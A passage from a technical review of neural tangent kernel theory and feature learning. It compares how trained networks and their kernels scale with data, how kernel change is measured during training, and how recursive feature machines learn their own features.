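With 1.6 million training images, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-5m and 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Adlam and colleagues quote accuracies of 89.4% and 89.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m. They do not list how many images that network used, so we can't tell from these results which model learns more from each example. If the network used far fewer images, it would be much more accurate than the kernel when both had the same amount of data.

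### Where the two curves separate

Göring and colleagues found that the training-set size at which a network starts to outperform its NTK depends strongly on the target. One target was a staircase function that depended on eight hidden coordinates out of 30 and had eight terms, the longest a product of seven coordinates. Another was a polynomial of degree five in three hidden directions out of 20. On both, the network and the kernel had similar errors up to about 1,000 examples, after which the network's error became orders of magnitude smaller. On the staircase, a network of width 2,000 had a test loss of 6.3 with 100 examples and $2\times10^{-7}$ with 20,000.

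On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its NTK improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 images. Göring and colleagues attribute the contrast with the staircase function to how much of each target lies in the kernel's leading *eigenfunctions*, the patterns it learns from the fewest examples. Image labels lie mostly in these patterns, so the kernel does well even with few images, but much of the staircase function lies outside them.

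"Separate" can also describe gaps of very different sizes. For the artificial targets, Göring and colleagues define a critical size beyond which the network's error stays below about a tenth of the kernel's. The gap is much smaller for image classifiers. The best kernel on CIFAR-10 makes 2.2 times as many errors as the matching network, and with the exponents for dogs and horses, going from a tie to a tenfold difference would take about 40 billion times as much data. The kernel's penalty can also shift the point of separation. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, Göring and colleagues used a penalty a hundred times larger above 8,000 images than below, and such a change can bend the kernel's curve near the point where the two models seem to separate.

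The critical size on the artificial targets did not depend on width once the network was wide enough. These networks used the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP, which sets the starting weights and learning rates so that the features keep changing however wide the network is. In the standard parameterisation, the critical size did vary with width, which Göring and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen hyperparameters. Their result suggests that width itself did not harm the networks of Vyas and colleagues, which probably got worse because the NTK parameterisation makes features change less as width grows.

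### When feature learning changes the exponent

A rough calculation suggests that training must change the order of more than a few of the kernel's eigenfunctions to improve the exponent. With $n$ examples, a kernel learns approximately the $n$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If the share of the target in the $k$-th eigenfunction falls as $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, the error is the sum of the shares beyond the $n$-th, which is about $n^{-\beta}$. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by a constant does not change their order, so it does not change the exponent. Moving a few useful eigenfunctions to the front lowers the error at first, but the rest of the target keeps roughly its place in the order, so the exponent returns to $\beta$ as $n$ grows.

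Training changes the exponent permanently only if it keeps moving useful eigenfunctions forward as the dataset grows. Suppose the target uses only the eigenfunctions in places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A fixed kernel with 10,000 examples then learns 100 useful eigenfunctions. If training moves all the useful ones to the front, the network can learn 10,000 of them from the same number of examples, and the exponent doubles.

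Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) argue in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* that feature learning can improve the rates at which error falls. Other theoretical work gives conditions for this improvement that agree with the rough calculation. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) considers a transformer, the standard design for language models, whose kernel drifts during training. If the kernel's eigenvalues keep falling at the same power, the data-scaling exponent is the same as for the linearised model, though the constants change. If training changes that power in the right direction, the exponent improves. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves bounds for transformers that train almost lazily, and notes that a kernel that aligns with the target during training could improve on the rate these bounds give.

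*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exponents for two simple networks that do learn features. The simpler one multiplies each input coordinate $x_i$ by two trainable weights, $a_i$ and $w_i$, and adds up the results. It can represent only linear functions, with coefficients $\theta_i=a_iw_i$. Weight decay penalises $a_i^2+w_i^2$, whose smallest value for a given $\theta_i$ is $2|\theta_i|$. Training both layers is therefore equivalent to linear regression with a penalty on $\sum_i|\theta_i|$, known as the *lasso*, which keeps a few large coefficients and sets many others to exactly zero.

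Let the true coefficients shrink as $i^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma>\tfrac12$, and let the labels contain some noise. With the best weight decay, the error falls as

$$n^{-(1-1/(2\gamma))},$$

up to logarithmic factors, even when $n$ is far smaller than the number of coordinates $d$. Ridge regression on the same inputs treats all coordinates alike and can explain only about a fraction $n/d$ of the target. For $\gamma=1$, $d=10{,}000$ and 100 examples, ridge regression leaves at least 99% of the variance unexplained, while the network's error is of order 10%. The second network squares its hidden units, and its error follows the same law with $n/d$ in place of $n$.

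The curve is a single power law only if the weight decay is suitable. With too little weight decay, the error falls at first, rises to a peak as $n$ approaches $d$, and then falls again in proportion to $d/n$. An exponent measured over a limited range of sizes could therefore come from any of these stages. The derivation extends equations beyond the conditions where they have been proved, though simulations agree with it closely.

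Tests on other networks are harder to interpret because several quantities usually grow together. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which random feature networks followed the scaling laws of linearised models but could not match the best results of feature-learning networks with the same compute. The comparison supports a lasting advantage for feature learning, but it does not isolate the data-scaling exponent because it also involves model size and training time.

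## Measuring how the tangent kernel changes during training

If feature learning improves the data-scaling exponent, training must keep moving useful eigenfunctions of the kernel toward larger eigenvalues. The test errors of finished models cannot show whether this happens, so several teams have computed the empirical NTK of finite networks at different stages of training and tested how well each kernel predicts.

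### Networks linearised before training

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) tested the kernel at initialisation on two convolutional networks, LeNet with about 60,000 weights and AlexNet with about 60 million. They linearised each network at its random starting weights, then trained both the network and its linearisation with squared error. LeNet classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and AlexNet classified ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of snake, chosen because they look alike.

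| Data | Network | Linearised network | Trained network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| MNIST | LeNet, 60 times wider | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 60 times wider | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
| Snakes | AlexNet | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
| Snakes | AlexNet, 4 times wider | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

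Six points is a large gap on MNIST, where a linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches about 92%. The gradient features of an untrained LeNet of ordinary width are therefore hardly better than the pixels. Extra width nearly closes the gap on MNIST but leaves a 13-point gap on CIFAR-10. The snake test set has only 500 photographs and each result comes from a single run, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points. The 18.6-point gap is much larger than that, but the small decrease with width could be due to chance.

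The linearised networks also did badly on their own training images. Linearised LeNet classified only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and linearised AlexNet only 54.7% of the snake images. LeNet's result is unsurprising, because fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations with 60,000 weights. AlexNet has 60 million weights for 130,000 equations, which should be more than enough to fit them. Samarin and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's gradient features vary mostly in a small number of directions, and that gradient descent makes little progress in the others. Raising the linearised AlexNet's learning rate from 0.1 to 1 and retuning its weight decay cut the gap from about 25 points to 18.6. Better optimisation might cut it further, so 18.6 points is an upper estimate of what AlexNet gained from changing its features.

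They also trained LeNet and its linearisation from the same starting weights on the same batches of MNIST digits, and tracked both outputs for single validation images. The outputs diverged immediately at ordinary width. They behaved more alike in wider versions, as the theory of lazy training predicts.

### Kernel distance and alignment

A gap at the end of training does not show when the kernel changed, or by how much. To measure this, one computes the kernel matrix on the same images at two moments. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the *kernel distance* between two such matrices, $K_0$ and $K_t$, as

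$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_0K_t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_0^2)\;\mathrm{tr}(K_t^2)}} .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each treated as a long list of numbers. The distance is zero when $K_t$ is a multiple of $K_0$, so it doesn't measure growth in the kernel's overall size. The *kernel velocity* is the distance between the kernels at two nearby moments, divided by the time between them.

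*Kernel-target alignment* uses the same cosine to compare a kernel with the labels. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, it replaces $K_0$ with the matrix $yy^\top$, whose entries are $+1$ for pairs of examples with the same label and $-1$ for other pairs. A kernel proportional to this matrix would be ideal, because its only eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue would be the target. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, removes the average from each kernel before computing the cosine, since a large constant part can hide other differences.

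The four-point XOR example shows how kernel distance and alignment differ. Before training, the infinite-width NTK has an alignment of 0.33 with the XOR labels. If training multiplied the eigenvalue of the label pattern by ten and left the others unchanged, the alignment would rise to 0.96, and the kernel distance from the start would be 0.42. Now suppose two of the four labels were wrong, so that every label equaled $x_1$, and training multiplied the eigenvalue of this pattern by ten instead. The kernel distance would be similar, at 0.37, but the alignment with the correct XOR labels would fall to 0.07.

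### Training normally, then freezing the kernel

Fort and colleagues wanted to know how long a network has to train before its kernel becomes a good one. They trained a 20-layer residual network normally up to epoch $t$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They then replaced the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around its weights at that point, and trained the expansion. The gradient features stay fixed after the switch. Switching at epoch 0 gives the ordinary linearised network, while switching later gives the features $t$ epochs to adapt.

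On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, switching to a fixed tangent kernel after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error that resulted from switching at epoch 0. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training, so the features did not need to change any further to reach that error.

Two choices in this experiment favour the linearised network. The linearised network starts from the output $f(x;\theta_t)$ that the real network has already reached, so after a late switch it already has some accuracy that does not depend on its kernel. Fort and colleagues also stopped training it at the point where its test error was lowest. Neither choice can easily explain a threefold improvement within four epochs, but both make the match at 30 to 90 epochs less impressive.

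They also tested whether freezing the kernel was harmful in itself or only because it removed the effect of a large learning rate. In a second version, they kept training the full network from epoch $t$ with a very low learning rate instead of linearising it. When they switched in the first few epochs, the full network still ended up better than the linearised one, but after a later switch the two did equally well. So kernel changes in the first few epochs help even when the steps are tiny, while any later disadvantage of the linearised network comes from losing the large steps.

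Fort and colleagues copied the network at different epochs, trained the copies on differently ordered batches, and measured the test error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. When they made the copies at the start of training, the error rose steeply along the line, so the copies had found separate solutions. When they made the copies after two or three epochs, the error hardly rose. The kernel velocity fell over the same few epochs and then settled at a constant value above zero. The velocity also followed this pattern with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate late in training do not explain it.

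### Whether the kernel stops improving

Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel changes in a fast phase followed by a slow one. They used the network and the dogs-and-horses task from their study of exponents. At many points during training, they extracted the kernel and fitted it to all 64,000 training images. Their regression leaves out the network's current output, so later kernels gain no advantage from how well the network already fits the data.

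For about the first half epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like its linearisation at the starting weights. After that, the kernel's test error fell roughly as a power law of training time. This trend continued until the measurements ended at 32 epochs, when the training error dropped below 5%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes. Suppose a kernel's error is 40% after one epoch and halves each time the number of epochs quadruples, so that it is 20% after four epochs, 10% after 16 and 5% after 64. On ordinary axes this looks like a sudden improvement followed by slow progress, because the error falls 20 points between epochs 1 and 4 but only 5 points between epochs 16 and 64. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line. Vyas and colleagues say that their results are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues for this reason. However, the choice of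 axes does not explain why copies of a network stop separating after two or three epochs.

The number of images also matters. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023) report in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that Fort and colleagues computed kernels on 500 images. For a network with ten outputs, the full kernel on all of CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 terabytes, because each pair of images needs a 10 × 10 table comparing each output's gradient on one image with each output's gradient on the other. Mohamadi and colleagues add up the ten outputs, divide by $\sqrt{10}$, and use the gradient of the result. Each pair then needs only one number, which shrinks the matrix to about 18 gigabytes.

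Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation, the relative error of this approximation falls as one over the square root of the width. No such proof covers trained networks, and in experiments with 1,000 images the difference between the approximate and full kernel matrices sometimes grew during training. The predictions from the two kernels still became almost identical within 50 epochs, which they could not explain.

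Using the approximation, they fitted kernels from four architectures to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Kernels from trained weights predicted better than kernels from the starting weights. In convolutional and wide residual networks, the kernel's accuracy kept changing until epoch 150, when the training error had already vanished. In fully connected networks and some versions of ResNet-18, it changed little after epoch 50. They measured only every 50 epochs, so they could not determine what happens in the first few epochs.

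### After-kernels and the amount of data

The *after-kernel* is the empirical NTK at the end of training. The name comes from Long (2021), *Properties of the After Kernel*, which evaluated kernels by training a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) with each one. A hard-margin SVM separates the training classes with the widest possible margin. Long chose it because, under certain conditions, a network trained to convergence gives the same classifier as a hard-margin SVM that uses the network's own after-kernel.

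For much of training, the support vector machine had a considerably lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, probably because the machine fits its readout completely while the network's readout is still changing. The features can therefore become useful well before the network's readout is fully fitted to them.

Vyas and colleagues studied how the after-kernel depends on the amount of training data. Let $K_m$ be the after-kernel of a network trained on $m$ images, and let $K_m(n)$ be its accuracy when fitted to $n$ images. They found that $K_n(n)$ is close to the accuracy of the network trained on the same $n$ images. The change in the kernel, followed by an ordinary kernel fit, therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage over its starting kernel. Little of that advantage seems to come from anything else, such as a peculiarity of how gradient descent fits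 the readout.

They next kept the final fit at 500 images and increased $m$ from 500 to about a million. The after-kernel improved over the whole range, so the network was still learning better features at about a million images of dogs and horses. By the rough calculation about eigenfunctions, the exponent can improve lastingly only if the features keep improving in this way.

If the improvement came from a kernel that stops changing after enough data, one could train a network once, keep its kernel, and get the network's exponent from then on. Vyas and colleagues tested this with kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images:

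| Model | Data-scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 |
| Kernel at initialisation | 0.185 |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 |
| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 |

The after-kernels have even lower exponents than the untrained kernel. This does not make them worse kernels, and the one from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000. A plausible reason is that an after-kernel already contains most of what its network learned. It has low error with very few examples and little left to gain from more, so its learning curve is fairly flat.

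### The after-kernel has already seen the labels

An after-kernel is a poor baseline for feature learning, because the network used the labels to build it. In networks without bias terms (constants that each neuron adds to its input), one can show that a close match with the after-kernel is almost guaranteed. If a ReLU network has $L$ layers of weights, multiplying all of them by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and then setting $c=1$ gives

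$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) = L\,f(x;\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x;\theta)=\frac{\theta}{L}\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

The gradients on the right are the after-kernel's features, so the trained network is a linear readout of those features with weights $\theta/L$. Regression with the after-kernel may choose different weights, but the network's own function is always among the possible solutions. A gap of zero between a network and its after-kernel is therefore not evidence that the network learned little, because the gap could be zero even if the network's features had changed completely.

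When the network and the regression use the same training images, the regression might do well merely because the kernel has memorised which of those images share a label. Vyas and colleagues checked this by fitting the after-kernel to new images. The accuracy was much the same, so the kernel has learned something that holds beyond its own training set. But this test uses $2n$ labelled images, $n$ for the network and $n$ for the regression, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a kernel method that uses only $n$. Likewise, $K_m(500)$ with $m$ equal to a million is not the accuracy of a method that learns from 500 examples.

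It is fairer to compare the after-kernel with the network's starting kernel by fitting both to the $n$ images that trained the network, so that both procedures use $n$ labels. The difference between their test errors measures how much the change in the kernel helped.

### Why a large change need not be a useful one

Göring and colleagues argue that most measures of feature learning record how much the features change, not how useful the change is. A measure that tracks usefulness should give clearly different values for real labels and randomly shuffled ones. On CIFAR-10, they computed the change in the tangent kernel as one minus the CKA between the initial and final kernels, and its values for real and shuffled labels were not clearly different.

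This result shows that a kernel can change just as much without becoming useful. It is weaker evidence about whether larger changes tend to accompany larger gains, because the network in this experiment did not clearly outperform its own NTK even on the real labels, so there was little gain to detect.

The staircase target is a harder test for their argument, because there the network does far better than its kernel. With more than about 3,000 examples, the kernel changed more on real labels than on shuffled ones, as expected if kernel change measures useful learning. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100 and trained again, this difference disappeared, while the test error stayed almost the same. This counts against using kernel change as a measure of usefulness, because such a measure should not depend on a setting that has so little effect on the error.

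The unchanged error is surprising because a large output scale normally makes training lazy, and fixed kernels do badly on staircases. The optimiser, AdamW, may be the reason. It rescales each gradient so that step size depends little on gradient size, so the weights may have kept moving far enough to learn the target despite the larger output.

Göring and colleagues found the same problem with a measure based on the last layer. It counts how many leading eigenfunctions of the last layer's kernel are needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. Real and shuffled labels gave similar counts, even though a small count is supposed to mean strong feature learning. When they replaced the network's output with the true target function, the count followed the test error closely on staircase functions. This version of the measure requires knowing the target function.

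Alignment with the labels is closer to a measure of usefulness than kernel distance is, though it can still mislead. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the CKA between the labels and the kernel of each layer in 36 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. All the networks had over 95% training accuracy, but their test accuracies ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. One network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images and a test accuracy of only 75.2%. These are the correlations between alignment and test accuracy:

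| Images | Last layer | Average over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Test images | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Alignment on the training images can come from memorisation, which explains why alignment on test images predicts accuracy better. Some training choices also affect alignment and accuracy differently. Momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier ones, had a correlation of 0.94 with last-layer alignment on the training images but only 0.45 with test accuracy. For data augmentation, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.81. In a separate experiment, Canatar and Pehlevan trained a fully connected network on MNIST and found that its tangent kernel also became strongly aligned with the labels during training.

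### The geometry of the features

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measure the features themselves instead of the change in a kernel. The test images of each class produce a cloud of last-layer feature vectors. They divide the classes into two groups at random and find how many random dimensions they must keep for a flat boundary to still separate the two groups' clouds. The number of classes divided by this number of dimensions is roughly the *manifold capacity*, which is high when the clouds are compact and easy to separate.

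Capacity is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1+R^{-2}}{D},$$

where the radius $R$ is the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the class varies. With $R=1$ and $D=20$, the capacity is 0.10. Halving the radius raises it to 0.25, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.20. Two networks can therefore reach the same capacity in different ways. As Chou and colleagues moved two-layer networks away from lazy training, both radius and dimension shrank at first. When the features changed even more, the dimension went on shrinking while the radius grew again.

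On artificial data, capacity distinguished degrees of feature learning better than weight change, accuracy or the alignment of the tangent kernel with the labels. Chou and colleagues also prove that, in the one-gradient-step setting of Ba and colleagues, capacity rises with the step size and test accuracy rises with capacity.

Both the experiment and the proof use a training setting, either the output scale or the step size, as the true amount of feature learning. Göring and colleagues found that the output scale can change without affecting the error, so part of their objection remains unanswered. Capacity should still do better on shuffled labels, since Chou and colleagues compute it from the real classes of test images, and a network that has only memorised shuffled labels need not keep those classes apart.

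Capacity also reflects useful features that exist before training. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on simple decision tasks. Networks that started with low-rank weight matrices changed more during training than those that started with high-rank ones. Both kinds finished with about the same capacity because the low-rank networks had started with less. Measuring only the change would have suggested that the low-rank networks ended up with better features.

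Whether a change is useful also depends on the task. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different output scales, froze them, and fitted a new linear readout to classify CIFAR-100. Moderate feature learning improved CIFAR-100 accuracy compared with lazy training. With very strong feature learning, CIFAR-100 accuracy dropped sharply but CIFAR-10 accuracy did not, so measuring the feature-learning gap on CIFAR-10 alone would have missed the loss. In one of the two architectures, the CIFAR-100 classes had become more spread out in the feature space, and in the other they varied in more directions.

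### Drift under cross-entropy

The theorems about lazy training mostly assume squared error, while most classifiers train with cross-entropy. For labels $y=\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the label, so training can stop there. Cross-entropy keeps falling as $yf(x)$ grows and never reaches zero, so training can always lower it further by increasing the weights.

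Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that this eventually takes the kernel away from the NTK, however wide the network is. Their theorem covers fully connected networks and a simple kind of residual network, trained in continuous time. If $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on $n$ training examples, then for some pair of inputs

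$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\big|K_t(x,x')-K_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x')\big| \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the kernel stayed close to the NTK forever. Yu and colleagues prove that all the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix are positive for these architectures, so the eigenvalues of the network's own kernel matrix would stay above some positive number. Training would then make progress on every example, and the loss would approach zero. That can happen only if the outputs on the training examples grow without limit, which requires some weights to do the same. But in these architectures, such growth makes the kernel grow without limit, so it cannot have stayed close to the NTK.

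The right-hand side does not depend on the width, whereas under squared error the largest difference shrinks to zero as the width grows. However, the guaranteed drift is only $5\times10^{-7}$ with $\lambda_0=1$ and 1,000 examples. The theorem also fixes the width and lets training continue forever. If the training time is fixed and the width increases instead, the network still stays close to its kernel, so a very wide classifier may follow the NTK throughout any practical training run.

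In experiments, the drift was much larger than the bound. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and the kernel values they tracked moved steadily away from their initial values. Yu and colleagues have not proved that the kernel grows to infinity or determined how fast it changes.

Some of this drift may not be feature learning in any useful sense. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, tripling all the weights multiplies the kernel by nine. The difference from the NTK becomes very large, but the kernel distance of Fort and colleagues is zero, and regression with no penalty makes the same predictions. Yu and colleagues do not separate this growth from changes in how similar images are under the kernel, relative to one another.

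The loss function may also have affected the test with shuffled labels. Göring and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with cross-entropy for 2,500 epochs before comparing the kernels. CKA ignores growth in the kernel's overall scale, but training this long could have changed the kernel in other ways, whether the labels were real or shuffled. Repeating the comparison with squared error, or with much shorter training, would show how much of the similarity between the two cases comes from the loss.

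## Kernel methods that learn their own features

Regression with an after-kernel can match a trained network, but it requires training the network first. Several teams have built kernel methods that instead learn their own features from the labels. These methods are a useful control for the feature-learning gap because a fixed kernel differs from a trained network in two ways. Its features cannot adapt, and it predicts from similarities to the training examples. If a kernel method matches the network once its features can adapt, then the use of kernels did not cause the gap, and missing feature learning is a better explanation.

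The argument holds only if the adaptive and fixed kernels differ in little besides their features. In practice, the adaptive kernel often comes with more data augmentation or a different kind of regularisation, and either can raise accuracy by itself.

### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the *recursive feature machine*, or RFM. It uses a Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance, and learns how to measure the distance:

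$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|x-z\|_M\big), \qquad \|x-z\|_M^2 = (x-z)^\top M\,(x-z).$$

The matrix $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction of the input counts. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel regression $f$ to the labels with the current $M$, which starts as the identity matrix.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at every training example, and replace $M$ by
$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

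This matrix is the *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP. It uses gradients with respect to the input, not the weights as in the tangent kernel. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared slope of $f$ along $u$. If the prediction hardly changes in some direction, differences between inputs in that direction have little effect on the next fit.

An RFM is equivalent to ordinary kernel regression on the transformed inputs $M^{1/2}x$. It learns only one linear transformation of the input, and everything after that stays fixed. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually run at most ten rounds, raise the AGOP to the power 1/4 or 1/2, and keep the round with the best validation result. The first round is the fixed kernel, so an RFM can fall back on it when learning features doesn't help.

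The XOR example shows what one round does. Add a third coordinate that has no influence on the label $x_1x_2$, and train on all eight points with coordinates $\pm1$. Suppose the first fit is slightly wrong and comes out as $f(x)=x_1x_2+0.2\,x_3$. Its gradient is $(x_2,\,x_1,\,0.2)$. In the average over the eight points, the off-diagonal products cancel, which leaves

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

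The distance between two points that differ only in $x_3$ has fallen from 2 to 0.4, while the distance between points that differ only in $x_1$ is still 2. The next fit will therefore depend less on $x_3$. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with the label by itself, but both keep their full weight because the first fit already uses their product.

With few examples in high dimension, the first fit captures little of the target beyond its low-degree part. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* proves that the fit's gradients can still reveal the hidden directions, and that one RFM update then amplifies those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) finds, more pessimistically, that the relevant directions receive a vanishing share of the AGOP's total weight even when averaged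 over unlimited fresh inputs. Both can be true. If one relevant direction has weight 10 and 999 irrelevant ones have weight 1 each, the relevant direction has only 1% of the total, but the update still stretches it about threefold relative to each of the others.

### Resemblance to a network's first layer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the AGOP because they believe networks learn features in the same way. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, $W^\top W$ describes which input directions the layer amplifies. Their *Deep Neural Feature Ansatz* is the hypothesis that training makes $W^\top W$ proportional to the network's AGOP, taken with respect to the layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices.

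Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. For a network $f(x)=g(Wx)$, the gradient is $W^\top\nabla g(Wx)$, so the AGOP equals $W^\top A\,W$, where $A$ is the average outer product of the gradients of $g$. The AGOP and $W^\top W$ therefore share the factor $W$ whatever the network has learned, and they are approximately proportional whenever $A$ is close to a multiple of the identity.

Comparing a network with a separately fitted RFM avoids this problem, because the RFM is fitted without using $W$. On 12 tasks with photographs of celebrities' faces, such as detecting glasses, the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the network's first layer. This is good evidence that the two methods find the same most important direction. It is weaker evidence about the remaining directions, and no evidence about deeper layers, which an RFM does not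 have. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative to the ansatz, a different condition on the learned weights that it derives from first principles.

### What reweighting the inputs adds

In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM on 553 photographs of airplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The RFM fitted the training images perfectly from the first round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over the following rounds, as $M$ concentrated on the star. The kernel, the solver and the data stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the learned features. The improvement is so large because a few pixels are enough to identify the class.

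The gain was smaller on the 121 tabular tasks. The RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy and the fixed Laplace kernel 83.8%, so learning $M$ removed about a tenth of the errors. The NTK averaged 82.7% and trained networks 79.4%. Feature learning helped the kernel, but the networks were less accurate than both fixed kernels, so there was no network advantage for feature learning to explain.

Images are a better test. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional NTKs in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023). Their *ConvRFM* computes the AGOP with respect to small image patches, so $M$ acts on every patch like a learned first layer. The deep version then draws random filters from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $M$, passes the images through them, and repeats the procedure on the result. The table compares it with the fixed kernel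 and a network of three convolutional layers. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Fixed kernel | Deep ConvRFM | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.38% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| EMNIST | 86.01% | 87.60% | 88.35% |
| GTSRB | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |

On the first three datasets, the network beats the fixed kernel. Letting the kernel learn features closes two thirds of the gap on EMNIST and four fifths on GTSRB, and on SVHN the kernel overtakes the network. On the last two datasets, the network loses to the fixed kernel, and learning features barely improves the kernel. We would expect this pattern if the network's lead came from feature learning. However, five datasets and one small architecture are limited evidence, and the gaps on EMNIST and GTSRB are only a point or two.

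These kernels have no global average pooling, so the experiment cannot explain the best-known gap, which is between pooled networks and pooled kernels on CIFAR-10. With pooling, computing a single kernel matrix takes hundreds of GPU hours, and each round needs a new one.

The 2025 version, *xRFM*, is for tabular data. It fits a quick RFM to a sample of the data, splits the data at the median along the leading eigenvector of the AGOP, and repeats this on each half until no part has more than about 60,000 examples. Each part then gets its own RFM, so different regions of the data can have different features. Suppose the label depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. A single RFM can only learn that all seven coordinates matter, while xRFM splits on $x_0$ and learns the three relevant coordinates on each side.

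On the TALENT benchmark, Beaglehole and colleagues found that xRFM beat all 31 other methods, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, across 100 regression datasets, and came third across 200 classification datasets. It was significantly better than both kernel ridge regression and the original RFM. But xRFM also chooses among a wider family of kernels and can adapt their bandwidth to each part of the data. The published comparison does not include a fixed kernel with the same choices, which would show how much of the gain comes from learned features.

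Recursive feature machines (RFMs) sometimes perform worse than neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the RFM algorithm to close this gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted training data.

### Which inputs a kernel can discover

Theory can show when learned weights on the inputs pick out the right ones. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, study kernel ridge regression in which each coordinate has its own weight $\beta_j$:

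$$\min_{\beta}\,\min_{f}\; \mathbb E\big[(Y-f(\beta_1X_1,\dots,\beta_dX_d))^2\big] + \lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

This method uses the RFM's idea with a diagonal matrix, but minimises a single objective over both the function and the weights. If the relevant coordinates are independent of the irrelevant ones and the penalty is small, every global minimum gives nonzero weight to exactly the relevant coordinates.

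Gradient descent may stop at a point that is not a global minimum, so Ruan and colleagues also examine all the points where the objective is flat. If the irrelevant coordinates are Gaussian noise, every such point that has any predictive power gives them zero weight. Whether it keeps the relevant coordinates depends on the kernel. Start with all weights at zero and labels that average zero. Whether the objective falls when a coordinate $X$ gets some weight depends on an average over two independent examples $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$:

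$$\mathbb E\big[YY'\,|X-X'|\big]\ \text{for a Laplace kernel}, \qquad \mathbb E\big[YY'\,(X-X')^2\big]\ \text{for a Gaussian kernel}.$$

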